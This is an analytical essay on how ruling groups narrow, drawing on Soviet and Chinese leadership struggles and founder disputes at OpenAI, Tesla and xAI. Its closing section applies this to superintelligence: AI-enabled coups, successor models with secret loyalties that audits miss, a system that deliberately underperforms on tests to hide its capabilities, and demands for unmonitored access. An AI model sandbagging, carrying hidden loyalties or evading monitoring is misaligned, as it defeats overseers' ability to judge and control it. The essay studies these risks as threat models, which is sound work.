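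The security that Brezhnev's colleagues enjoyed led to stagnation. Officials kept their jobs for so long that the average age in the Politburo reached about 70, and three party leaders died in office between November 1982 and March 1985. The Politburo then chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev without arresting anyone or appealing to the army.

### China after Mao

Mao died on 9 September 1976. The Politburo Standing Committee then had four members: Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor; the elderly marshal Ye Jianying; and two radicals, Wang Hongwen and Zhang Chunqiao. The two radicals were allied with Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and the propagandist Yao Wenyuan, and their enemies later called the group the Gang of Four.

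Hua and Ye reportedly considered a vote in the Central Committee but were not sure of winning it, because many of its members owed their careers to the Cultural Revolution. They turned to Wang Dongxing, Mao's chief bodyguard, who commanded the troops guarding the leadership compound. On 6 October they invited Wang Hongwen and Zhang to a Standing Committee meeting, where the guards arrested them. Other guards arrested Jiang and Yao that night, and the Politburo approved the arrests only afterwards. A court later gave Jiang and Zhang suspended death sentences, which were never carried out, and sent the other two to prison.

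Hua then held the three most powerful offices: party chairman, premier and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Deng returned to work in 1977 at a lower rank, but he had friends throughout the army and had been a senior political commander in the civil war, when Hua was a local official. Hua gave up the premiership in 1980 and the other two offices in 1981. Deng took the military chairmanship, and his protégé Hu Yaobang became party leader. Hua stayed on the Central Committee until 2002.

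### Rules against another Mao

In August 1980 Deng told an enlarged Politburo meeting that the party concentrated too much power in individuals. He criticised leaders who held several posts at once, stayed in office for life or behaved like the head of a family. The party and the state adopted several remedies over the next two years:

- The party abolished the post of chairman, leaving a general secretary at its head, and its 1982 constitution banned personality cults.
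- The state constitution of 1982 limited the president and the premier to two consecutive five-year terms.
- The party set retirement ages for most officials, such as 65 for ministers.

These rules had a large gap. The presidency was mostly ceremonial, and neither the general secretary nor the chairman of the Central Military Commission had a term limit.

Deng was also strong enough to ignore the rules. In January 1987 he and other party elders forced General Secretary Hu Yaobang to resign at an irregular meeting, although only the Central Committee had the right to replace him. In 1989 the elders removed Hu's successor, Zhao Ziyang, who had opposed using martial law against protesters in Beijing, and replaced him with Jiang Zemin, the party secretary of Shanghai. Zhao lived under house arrest until he died in 2005.

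Leaders could also use age limits against their rivals. In 1997 Jiang's side persuaded Qiao Shi, a powerful colleague, to retire under a new limit of 70 for members of the Politburo, while Jiang stayed on at 71. In 2002 the limit fell to 68. Jiang handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao that November and the presidency the following March, but he kept the military chairmanship until September 2004. Hu was the first to hand over all three posts on schedule, giving Xi Jinping the party and military posts in November 2012 and the presidency four months later.

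### Rules, balance or prestige

The traditional explanation is that institutions decided these successions. Columbia SIPA's *'Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion' a new Book by CWP alum Joseph Torigian* (2022) summarises this view, in which communist parties gave competitors a place to debate policy, rules for choosing a leader, and a way to keep soldiers and policemen out of the contest. The 1957 crisis gives the view some support, since Khrushchev lost in the smaller committee but won in the one with higher authority. The handover to Hu Jintao also supports it, since he had no army of his own to help him claim power.

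Svolik would add that such rules last only while leaders are evenly matched with their colleagues. No one in Jiang's or Hu's generation had founded the state or led troops in the revolution, so both men had to take their colleagues seriously. This argument explains why Deng could ignore rules that restrained his successors. Its weakness is that outsiders usually judge how evenly matched leaders are by whether the rules hold.

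Torigian's book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) studies the defeats of Beria, the group of 1957, the Gang of Four and Hua. According to Shih's review, the book shows that personal prestige and the ability to mobilise the army and police determined who won. Torigian also emphasises old grudges and underhand manoeuvres, such as the use of compromising material. He rejects the idea that reformers won because the party preferred their policies.

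Hua's fall is good evidence for Torigian's argument about prestige, because Deng had the reputation while Hua held the offices. Deng's record was well known before the contest, so Torigian is not inferring his prestige from his victory. Prestige explains the 1957 contest less well. Molotov had joined the party before the revolution and worked with Lenin, but he lost to Khrushchev, who had the support of Zhukov and the KGB and held the execution lists.

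Force mattered in all these struggles, even when a committee voted. Soldiers arrested Beria, Zhukov's aircraft flew in the voters in 1957, and bodyguards arrested the Gang of Four. The votes were still useful because they showed everyone else who had won and made the result harder to reverse. But all four struggles in the book followed the death of a dominant ruler, when nobody knew how much authority the rules would have. They may be a weaker guide to calmer periods such as the 2002 handover, although a leader who controls the army can influence a vote without deploying troops.

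### How Xi escaped the rules

Xi began by using the party's disciplinary system. In July 2014 the party announced an investigation into Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen the police and sat on the Standing Committee until 2012. The party had never before prosecuted a serving or retired member of that committee for corruption. Zhou received a life sentence in 2015, which showed other retired leaders that leaving office no longer guaranteed their safety. Meanwhile, Xi took charge of new party commissions on reform and security, which left Premier Li Keqiang with less influence over the economy.

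In 2016 the party gave Xi the title of "core" of the leadership. At the 2017 congress it promoted nobody who looked like a successor, although Hu had spent ten years on the Standing Committee before taking over and Xi had spent five. On 11 March 2018 China's parliament voted 2,958 to two, with three abstentions, to remove the limit on presidential terms.

Xi could legally have led the party and the army without the 2018 amendment that removed the presidency's term limit. But since 1993 the same person had normally held all three posts, so a new president in 2023 would have looked like the next party leader. The amendment let Xi avoid naming an apparent successor. His colleagues had already lost power by then, and the lopsided vote reflected that loss more than it caused it.

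In October 2022 the party also set aside its age limit for leaders. Xi, aged 69, began a third term as party leader, and Zhang Youxia, a 72-year-old general, stayed in the Politburo. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left the leadership at 67, although the age limit would have allowed them another term.

### From seven commissioners to two

Xi chose the Central Military Commission that took office in October 2022. Four years later, only one of the other six members was still serving.

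| Member in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Still chairman |
| Li Shangfu | Dismissed as defence minister in October 2023 and expelled from the party in June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Suspended in November 2024 and expelled in October 2025 |
| He Weidong | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Under investigation from January 2026 and expelled that September |
| Liu Zhenli | Under investigation from January 2026 and expelled that September |
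| Zhang Shengmin | Vice-chairman since October 2025 |

Zhang Youxia's removal took eight months. China's party and state military commissions are separate on paper but work as one. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that Zhang and Liu Zhenli lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August but still formally held their seats on the party's. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported that on 21 September the Politburo expelled both men from the party, subject to confirmation by the Central Committee, and passed their cases to military prosecutors.

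The Central Committee met at the end of October. ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reports that it ratified 33 expulsions, promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo and announced no one for the five vacant military seats. Zhang had overseen the investigations of senior officers. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* quotes the analyst Neil Thomas as saying nobody else had joined the Politburo between congresses since 1994.

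Those empty seats make this a clear case of narrowing. The Chinese commission's only member besides Xi is now a general who became known for investigating other generals. When Chile's junta dismissed its air force commander, by contrast, another air force general took his place within days. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that dozens of less senior officers have filled posts below the commission. But James Char, a security scholar in Singapore, told the newspaper that he did not expect the commission itself to fill up until the party congress in late 2027.

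The purge soon reached another civilian leader. On 24 November Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) announced that Chen was suspected of violating discipline and law. Business Standard's *Xi probes Shanghai party chief, widening biggest shakeup in decades* (2026) notes that he was the fourth of the 24 Politburo members appointed in 2022 to come under investigation, after He Weidong, Zhang Youxia and Ma Xingrui, the former party chief of Xinjiang. Chen had not formally lost his seat, but the investigation left the Politburo with 21 active members, the fewest since 1999.

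Indian Defense News' *Xi's Triumphs And Tribulations As Purges Deepen Across China's Leadership* (2026) calls investigations on this scale unprecedented since Mao. That holds only if one leaves out October 1976, when Hua and Ye arrested four Politburo members in one night. The purge is also much smaller so far than Mao's or Stalin's. According to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 279 full and alternate members attended the October meeting, compared with the 376 elected in 2022. Even if every absent member had been purged, that would be 26 per cent, compared with 70 per cent of Stalin's 1934 Central Committee and perhaps half to two-thirds of the living members of Mao's.

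### Corruption, disloyalty or weakness

According to the official account, Zhang and Liu took huge bribes for promotions, formed cliques and were disloyal to the party. The bribery may well be real, since selling ranks is an old problem in the Chinese army. But corruption alone does not explain why Xi moved against Zhang, his closest military ally, in 2026. Their fathers had been close friends, and Xi had kept Zhang in office past the usual retirement age.

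The charges of corruption and factionalism also overlap. An officer who has paid Zhang for his rank owes his career to Zhang rather than Xi, much as many Egyptian officers owed theirs to Amer. Ruberry (2026), in *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*, reports that the accusation of forming cliques was described as unprecedented and a sharp message. Char thinks removing the followers of both Zhang and Miao Hua has strengthened Xi's control. If so, Xi has destroyed one military network without leaving another dominant.

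Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence official, denies that the purge has concentrated power in Xi personally and says it enforces the party's authority over the army. These explanations are hard to tell apart when the party's military commission consists of only Xi and one general. Tian's view would be better supported if the empty seats were regularly filled by officers with their own followings.

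Some observers see weakness instead. Xi had to remove men he had promoted himself, and in a speech published in October 2026 he complained that some directives "are not applied or are applied incorrectly". Officials may therefore not always obey him, but this does not show that they could remove him. After silencing his critics, Mao also struggled to learn what his officials were doing. If Xi's generals could credibly threaten him, he would have found it much harder to hold the second-ranking officer under investigation for eight months. Still, officers have little chance to show their strength in public, and a failed attempt to resist might never become known.

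### Which protections failed first, and how long they lasted

In the Soviet Union, the first part of collective leadership to fail was the separation of the posts of party leader and premier, which ended when Khrushchev, already party leader, became premier in 1958. The leaders separated the posts again in 1964 and kept them separate until the party lost power. Throughout this time, defeated colleagues remained safe, and the leadership could still remove a leader if enough members agreed and the police cooperated.

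In China, the first protection to fail was the Central Committee's right to dismiss the party leader, which Deng and the elders overrode in 1987. No new ruler gained lasting control as a result, because the elders were old and chose successors with much less authority than Deng. Under Xi, retired leaders lost their safety in 2014, the practice of preparing a successor ended in 2017, presidential term limits ended in 2018, and the age convention ended in 2022. Two of the informal protections ended before the written term limits, so colleagues who waited for a plain breach of the constitution would have waited until Xi had the votes to amend it.

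How long collective rule lasted depends mainly on whether Khrushchev and Deng count as dominant rulers.

| Period counted as collective rule | Years |
|---|---:|
| Soviet Union, from Stalin's death in 1953 to 1990, when power moved from the Politburo to a new presidency | 37 |
| The same period without Khrushchev's dominance from 1957 to 1964 | about 30 |
| China, from Mao's death in 1976 to the end of presidential term limits in 2018 | about 41 |
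| China, from Deng's death in 1997 to 2018 | 21 |

The shorter figures probably better indicate how long a committee of near-equals can govern such a state. Even 21 years may be too high for China, because Zhou Yongkang's prosecution and Xi's new commissions had changed the balance of power about four years before the constitution was amended.

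## Founders and control in technology companies

The founders of a company can ask a court to enforce their rules for sharing power, whereas the Soviet and Chinese leaders had to enforce theirs themselves. Founders still often lose their posts, and control frequently passes to an investor or a hired manager rather than to another founder.

### How often founders are pushed out

Wasserman (2011), in *The Founder's Dilemma*, analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old. In the fourth year 40 per cent still held the post, and fewer than a quarter led their company when it went public.

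Wasserman presented other data in a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme. In those data, half of the founders had lost the top job a little after four years, and boards initiated 73 per cent of the replacements. If that percentage was constant over time, boards pushed out slightly more than a third of founding chief executives in about four years.

Founders can be replaced even when their companies succeed. Thompson and Chen (2015), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish start-ups and expected replacement to be most likely in the worst and the best performers. They reasoned that a good business can outgrow its founder, and that an able founder's talent can be wasted on a poor business. Some founders may therefore be replaced without a power struggle.

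A growing company needs money and skills from outside, and the people who supply them want some control in return. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2016), a study of 6,130 American start-ups, found that companies were worth significantly less if the founder was still chief executive or controlled the board. This doesn't prove that giving up control makes a company more valuable, because investors may insist on control mainly where they already see promise.

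A founder who stops being chief executive may stay in another role. The largest recent data on departures come from Carta, which keeps shareholder records for start-ups. *1 in 4 VC-Backed Startups Lose a Founder by Year 4* (Walker, 2024) uses records on 13,133 founders. The title refers to companies, but the underlying figure appears to be the percentage of founders who had left. The percentage of companies that lost a founder could be higher, because if a quarter of the founders in two-person teams leave, between a quarter and half of the companies lose at least one.

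Carta's *Dynamic duos* finds that more than 40 per cent of the two-founder teams formed between 2016 and 2018 broke up within eight years. Real pairs therefore survive more often than the expulsion game predicts, since in that game every unequal pair shrinks to one. However, a break-up can be friendly, and at least some of Carta's figures leave out companies that have closed, though many quarrels presumably ended in closure.

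### Shares, board seats and votes

When a company issues new shares, it dilutes existing shareholders, meaning they own a smaller percentage of the company. If two founders own 60 and 40 per cent of a million shares and the company sells 500,000 new ones to an investor, their stakes fall to 40 and 27 per cent. Walker's *Three Common Myths About Founders in VC-Backed Startups* reports that the median founding team owns 36 per cent after its first large round of investment.

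Ordinary dilution affects all founders alike, but a company can also dilute just one of them by issuing shares to everyone else. Eduardo Saverin, who paid for Facebook's first servers, began with about 30 per cent of the business in 2004. He fell out with Mark Zuckerberg over how much work Saverin was doing, and signed papers that moved the business into a new company. Early in 2005 that company issued millions of new shares to other people, which cut Saverin's stake to less than 10 per cent. He sued, and the company settled and recognised him as a co-founder again, and the shares he kept later made him a billionaire.

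Under vesting, founders earn their shares gradually, typically over four years according to Carta, and anyone who leaves early gives up the unearned shares. This discourages founders from leaving, but it also rewards those who stay for pushing someone out early. If three founders have 300 shares each and one leaves after a year with 75, the company cancels his other 225, and each remaining founder's stake rises from 33 to 44 per cent.

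The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so a founder's position depends on who chooses the directors. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning founded the electric car company Tesla in 2003. The next year, Elon Musk provided most of the money in the first large investment round and became chairman. In August 2007 the board removed Eberhard as chief executive, and he left the company within months. Two other men held the post before Musk took over in October 2008. Eberhard sued Musk, and their settlement allowed both to call themselves founders of Tesla.

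A founder can protect himself from the board with dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes per share than others. Zuckerberg's shares in Facebook, now called Meta, carry ten votes each and most other investors' shares carry one. If one person held all the ten-vote shares, he would need only a fraction *x* of the total to outvote everyone else, where

10x > 1 − x,

so slightly more than 9 per cent would be enough. In recent years Zuckerberg has held about 13 per cent of the company and about 60 per cent of the votes. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed ending the arrangement, but he can defeat the proposal by himself. He also decides who sits on the board that could dismiss him. Within the company, his position is close to that of Svolik's established autocrat, although his shareholders can sell their shares or sue him.

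### The 2017 dispute at OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. By 2017 its leaders thought they needed billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They began to discuss forming a for-profit company, and disagreement over who would control it ended the partnership.

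In emails published by OpenAI (2024), Musk proposed that his round of investors, in which he would have a large majority, appoint four directors. Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Altman would hold three more seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because he expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members. At 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

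Under the same proposal, nobody could add or remove a director unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. With four of the seven seats, Musk could have blocked every new director and kept his majority indefinitely. The other three directors could also have blocked his candidates, but a deadlock would have left him in charge. The veto in Chile's junta favoured Pinochet in the same way.

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting the plan. On 20 September 2017 they wrote to Musk that it gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that they feared he would keep that control whatever his intentions at the time. Their fear illustrates the commitment problem. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once AGI was in sight "the company will be much more important than any individual". They also admitted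 that they had been afraid to raise these concerns and that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing the point.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman questioned Altman too. They valued him as a counterweight to Musk, but they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive and asked how AGI related to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with the nonprofit.

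Two months later the others considered removing Musk from the board. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes Brockman's journal: "the true answer is that we want him out". Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong to force Musk out, and they did not remove him. Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, failed to persuade them, and resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

OpenAI selected these documents while Musk was suing it, and its claim that he spoke of his children controlling AGI is one side's recollection. But the September email is also in the court record, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* likewise traces the lawsuit to a struggle over the top job, which eventually went to Altman.

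### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly to him. That condition was met after three directors left in 2023.

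The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and he owned no shares with which to fight back. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever also signed their letter. The employees were loyal to Altman, and they also had money at stake because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

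Nasser had met the same obstacle in 1962, when Egypt's officers lined up behind Amer. In both cases, those with formal authority could not replace the people who refused to go along. The employees' success also qualifies what Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017, since the threat to leave was still powerful when nearly everyone made it together. But OpenAI had not yet reached the stage the two men were worried about, and could not have continued without its staff.

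Sutskever left in May 2024 and started a rival laboratory. John Schulman, another founder, moved to Anthropic, a competitor, that August. By then only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained: Altman, Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. Rulers who survive a coup attempt also tend to lose opponents and gain power, but the comparison is imperfect. Several of the eleven, including Musk, had left years before the crisis, and Altman came back to a board that he had not chosen alone.

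### Restructuring and the lawsuit

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit controls it and holds a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. Formally, this structure prevents the outcome the founders feared in 2017, because no individual holds a majority of the votes. The events of November 2023 suggest that the nonprofit's control also depends on whether its board can replace a popular chief executive.

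Musk asked a federal court in California to undo OpenAI's restructuring, arguing that its leaders had betrayed a charity he had helped to fund. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he also wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late.

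The Decoder (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline for suing, so the verdict did not settle who had kept the original bargain. The law allowed three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had not grasped the full extent of the change until 2023, while OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier. Allies in Svolik's model can likewise recognise a breach too late to punish it.

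Musk's case against OpenAI was unfinished as of August 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The judge adopted the jury's finding on 20 May. Musk announced an appeal and asked for a separate final judgment so that he could begin it, but the court had not issued one and he had not filed a formal notice of appeal. The parties were in mediation and still arguing over his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims. A separate antitrust case by his companies was continuing in Texas in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*.

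### xAI and Anthropic

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 with eleven other people. Daily Sabah's *Exodus grows as 2 co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign* reported that six of the twelve founders were still there in February 2026, days after Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced that it would buy xAI. By the end of March, Ross Nordeen had left and only Musk remained, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026).

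If each founder independently had a one in four chance of leaving, roughly Carta's four-year rate, the chance of all eleven leaving would be about one in four million, so they must have had reasons in common. Musk said that xAI had not been built properly the first time and that he was rebuilding it. The takeover changed the founders' jobs, and there were reported tensions over the performance of xAI's models. It is often unclear whether a founder resigned or was forced out, although Geo News' *Elon Musk lost every xAI cofounder* says that Nordeen was abruptly cut off from the company's systems.

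xAI probably never had a ruling group in the sense used here, although the departure of its other founders looks like the purest case of narrowing in the industry. Musk brought those founders in and controlled the company from the start, so they had no power to block him even before they left. Kaunda's hand-picked party committee in Zambia was in a similar position.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and all seven were still with the company at the start of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he gave the founders equal shares, against advice that such a large group would fall apart. A group of seven nearly equal members would also be stable in the expulsion game, but Anthropic is weak evidence for that model. At Carta's rate, about one in eight teams of seven would keep everyone for four years by chance. The founders had also chosen to leave OpenAI together,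 and the company's rapid growth gave each of them a good reason to stay.

### How far the comparison holds

A founder who loses a power struggle risks much less than a member of a junta does. Saverin kept a fortune, Sutskever founded another laboratory, and Musk built a rival company and sued his former partners. A Soviet leader who lost to Stalin in the 1920s could not set up a competing party. Because founders can leave safely, they probably leave over disagreements that would not make a frightened minister resign. Carta's departure rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often ruling groups break up.

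The figures on chief executives apply even less well to ruling groups. Investors and boards decide many contests for control of a company, and they can remove a founder who has already defeated all his partners. Most ruling groups have no outsider with that power over them. Eastern Europe's communists had Stalin, but no contract bound him, and he could change his mind about whom to protect.

Other findings depend less on the courts. Partners exclude one another without any threat of violence, so fear of being killed cannot be the only reason groups narrow. Saverin lost most of his influence through a share issue, much as Stalin's colleagues lost theirs to new commissions. The OpenAI board was defeated even though company law was on its side.

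Contracts did little to keep these founders together. They mostly protected what a founder could keep after leaving. Saverin's settlement, for example, gave him shares and a title but not his former role in the company.

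## What the evidence implies for a small group controlling superintelligence

A small group that controlled superintelligence would have no court above it, so its members could not sue one another for a settlement, as Saverin did. A member who lost a power struggle might also have nowhere to start a rival. In those respects the group would resemble a junta more than a company. Unlike every junta so far, though, it might not depend on people who could refuse to fight or work for it.

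### Ruling without human supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, mainly argues that a few people, or even one, could seize a state if AI did the work of soldiers, officials and other workers. The argument also applies among the winners. A leader has to earn the loyalty of human soldiers and officials, but whoever builds an AI workforce could make it loyal to one person. That person could then replace even the allies who helped him take power.

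Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In 2025 it said these capabilities were far beyond anything then available. It also expects the public to push for military AI that obeys the law as well as its commanders. The danger is that the rules may not specify which comes first, or that a threat of war may rush the systems into use before this is settled.

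In the expulsion game, AI forces loyal to a member would add to his weight. In the group with weights of 3, 4 and 5, member 5 would need to gain only slightly more than 2 to outweigh the other two combined and expel them both. If members 3 and 4 saw this coming, they could expel him first, but member 4 would then expel member 3. Member 3 would be expelled either way, so he has little reason to help.

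AI forces would also make rebellion less likely to succeed. A ruler whose AI does everything his allies used to do would survive even if every ally deserted him. In the earlier invented example, the leader had to gain power three times without being punished before his allies could no longer threaten him, but a security force that never changes sides might make him safe in one step.

Power could also shift before the allies had time to respond. Forethought suggests that an AI system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. If a ruling committee met once a week, a member with exclusive access to such a system could do seven months to seven years of planning between meetings. Stalin took about seven years to push his rivals out of the leadership. The comparison exaggerates the danger because factories and weapons would still take time to build, but changing who has access to a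 computer system takes very little time.

The allies might not notice the change either. A chief executive could cite productivity to demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to the best systems, and a head of state could cite national security. Both requests have an innocent explanation, like the appointment of a new police chief in Svolik's account. A system loyal to one person could even do badly on tests deliberately, so that his colleagues underestimated its capabilities.

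### AI as an enforcer

The same technology might make promises believable. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes the ability to build AI with chosen goals as a possible solution to commitment problems. People who disagree could jointly design a system that represents their compromise, then give it enough military power to enforce the terms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise suggests that AI agents could make commitments believable, including ones that depend on complex conditions.

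Human guards make poor enforcers because they have their own interests and can change sides. An AI enforcer could preserve a detailed understanding of what the parties meant by their agreement and apply it to cases they had not foreseen. If its behaviour seemed to drift, the parties could restart it from the original version, or let many copies vote on a difficult case.

An enforcer could also monitor everyone's orders to the AI workforce. If all members trusted this monitoring, a leader could no longer gain power through the half-hidden steps in Svolik's model. The enforcer could also punish violations, which would help in Luo's model, where good information alone does not prevent a fight.

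Nobody has tested any of this. Forethought argues that such institutions are feasible with human-level AI, without claiming that they are likely. It assumes that developers will have learned to give AI the goals they intend. The parties could begin with a system that would probably last a few decades and strengthen it later. In a ruling group, though, a gradual start gives the strongest member time to escape the agreement.

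A simpler weakness, noted in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), is that a user might get out of a commitment by shutting the agent down. The enforcer protects nobody if any one member can switch it off. Preventing that requires an enforcer stronger than all of them, and they may then be stuck with their mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of agreements that last indefinitely even if both parties come to regret them.

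Commitments can also help an aggressor. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that they can stabilise mutually beneficial agreements but also make threats more effective. A member might, for example, irrevocably instruct his own systems to destroy the group's data centres unless the others met his demands.

### Binding promises in a group of three

Nothing enforces promises in the expulsion game, and three members with weights of 3, 4 and 5 all survive because no two of them can trust each other. Suppose an AI could enforce any promise between two members. The results below are newly derived from the rules of the game and are not findings of Acemoglu and colleagues.

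| Who remains | Member 3's share | Member 4's share | Member 5's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three | 25.0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 0 |
| 3 and 5 | 37.5% | 0 | 62.5% |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 44.4% | 55.6% |

Members 3 and 4 each do best in a pair with the other. They promise to spare each other, the AI makes the promise binding, and they expel member 5. Enforcement therefore stops the group from narrowing to one person, but it also causes the expulsion of member 5, who would have been safe without it. In a group of seven nearly equal members, four could expel the other three in the same way and raise their shares from about 14 to 25 per cent each.

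If the AI can also enforce any division of the prize, no agreement between two members is safe until they have signed it. Member 5 could offer member 3 half of the prize, which is better than 42.9 per cent. Member 4, facing expulsion, could then offer member 5 a 60 per cent share. Whatever two members agree, the third can offer one of them more, so each member has a reason to sign a deal before the others do.

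All three members can be safe if they make a binding agreement before any two of them do. The agreement would have to protect every member and forbid the AI to enforce a private pact against any of them. Once the members know their weights, those with weights 3 and 4 have no reason to sign, because they gain from expelling the member with weight 5. Before they know, each member is equally likely to have any of the three weights. His expected share is then a third with or without the agreement, but without it he has a one in three chance of being expelled, so he has reason to sign if he dislikes that risk.

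Real partners have a similar opportunity to make a deal while nobody knows who will end up strongest. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that deals made at this stage tend to reflect mutual benefit, while later ones reflect bargaining power. However, OpenAI's founders failed to agree on control in 2017, long before they had anything like superintelligence, because Musk's money already made him stronger than the rest.

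Forethought also recommends a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when the parties made them. That is sensible in general, but an exception in an agreement against expulsion is dangerous because it can be misused, as when Chile's junta used a clause about permanent disability to remove a healthy general.

### Four ways to assign control

How far a group narrows would depend heavily on whose orders the system obeys. The table applies the logic of the expulsion game to four possible rules, assuming that nobody tampers with the system and that its orders decide every dispute.

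| The system obeys | People left with power in a group of three | In a group of seven |
|---|---:|---:|
| One named person | 1 | 1 |
| Any member | 1 | 1 |
| A majority, with equal votes | 2 | 4 |
| All members together | 3 | 7 |

If the superintelligence obeys one person, the ruling group has already narrowed to that person, even if everyone else keeps an office and a share of the benefits. That person may never need to remove the others, because they can't stop him. They would be like the members of Kaunda's hand-picked committee in Zambia, whom he could dismiss at will.

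A system that obeys any member sounds more equal but is probably the most dangerous arrangement, since each member can order it to expel the others. Even people who prefer to share power might strike out of fear. Suppose each member values sharing at 90, ruling alone at 80 and expulsion at zero, and whoever gives the order first always wins. Striking is worth 80. If there is a chance *x* that somebody else will strike, waiting is worth

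90(1 − x).

Striking is therefore better once *x* is above one in nine. If a member suspects his colleagues have done the same calculation, *x* may already be higher than that.

Under majority rule with equal votes, two of three members can have the system expel the third. The remaining pair is stable because neither member alone has a majority. By the same reasoning, groups with equal votes are stable at sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so a group of seven shrinks to four. Groups whose members have nearly equal weights are stable at 1, 3, 7 and 15.

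A casting vote would protect all three members, provided that everyone knows in advance who would hold it in each possible pair. After two members expelled the third, the one with the casting vote could expel his partner, so the partner should refuse to join him. But the partner has to see that danger in time, and in Jandoc and Juarez's experiment about half of the weakest players accepted an offer to join such a pair.

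If the system obeys only unanimous orders, members cannot use it to expel one another. A single member can also block any change to the system's existing instructions, much as Pinochet's veto protected his executive power. A member who got the group to approve a standing order in his favour could then keep it in force on his own.

Unanimity also depends on who counts as a member. Killing a member removes his veto if the system no longer requires his consent, and makes the system unusable if it still does. One remedy is for each member to name a successor who automatically takes his place. His rivals would then gain less by removing him, as the Chilean junta found when Matthei took over Leigh's seat.

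### When one member controls training or security

None of these rules is much use if one member can secretly change how the system behaves. The others may believe that it obeys a majority, or all of them, when it actually obeys him. Forethought warns that one generation of AI could build such a secret loyalty into the next. An audit by the other members might miss the loyalty if their auditors had weaker AI or could not examine the training data.

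A member could also gain control without openly breaking with the others. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional company, Apex AI, that has three of the nine seats on a council directing American AI development. Apex cannot win a vote alone, but it provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Several years later, systems run by Apex and another company draft most proposals, evaluate the options and control what information reaches the other members. The two companies' executives could seize the council but do not need to.

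The scenario is fiction and shows only that such a path is conceivable, but it has close historical parallels. Stalin's Secretariat handled appointments for a party that he did not yet dominate, and Saddam ran the service that watched his comrades. The people who assign access to a superintelligence, train its successors and monitor its users would hold similar posts. Goldring and Matthews's findings suggest that these people would also be in danger, because they could remove the leader.

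Giving each member of a ruling group an AI system that the others cannot alter would offer some protection. Forethought recommends a similar approach for governments, which it says should buy military AI from several independent providers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The arrangement would resemble Chile's separate armed services, but a small lead in AI might grow much faster than a lead in ships or aircraft. Separate systems could also lead to war, as separate forces did in Sudan, where two commanders fought over merging them.

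### The case for joint control

Some people who expect superintelligence to obey its owners would prefer that very few people control it. They fear that many people with powerful systems would race to develop new weapons and that the most ruthless would win. On this view, a small cooperative group controlling one system is safer than a single ruler, provided that no member can gain from a power struggle. If the system acted on a rough average of the members' wishes, one exceptionally cruel member would have much less influence.

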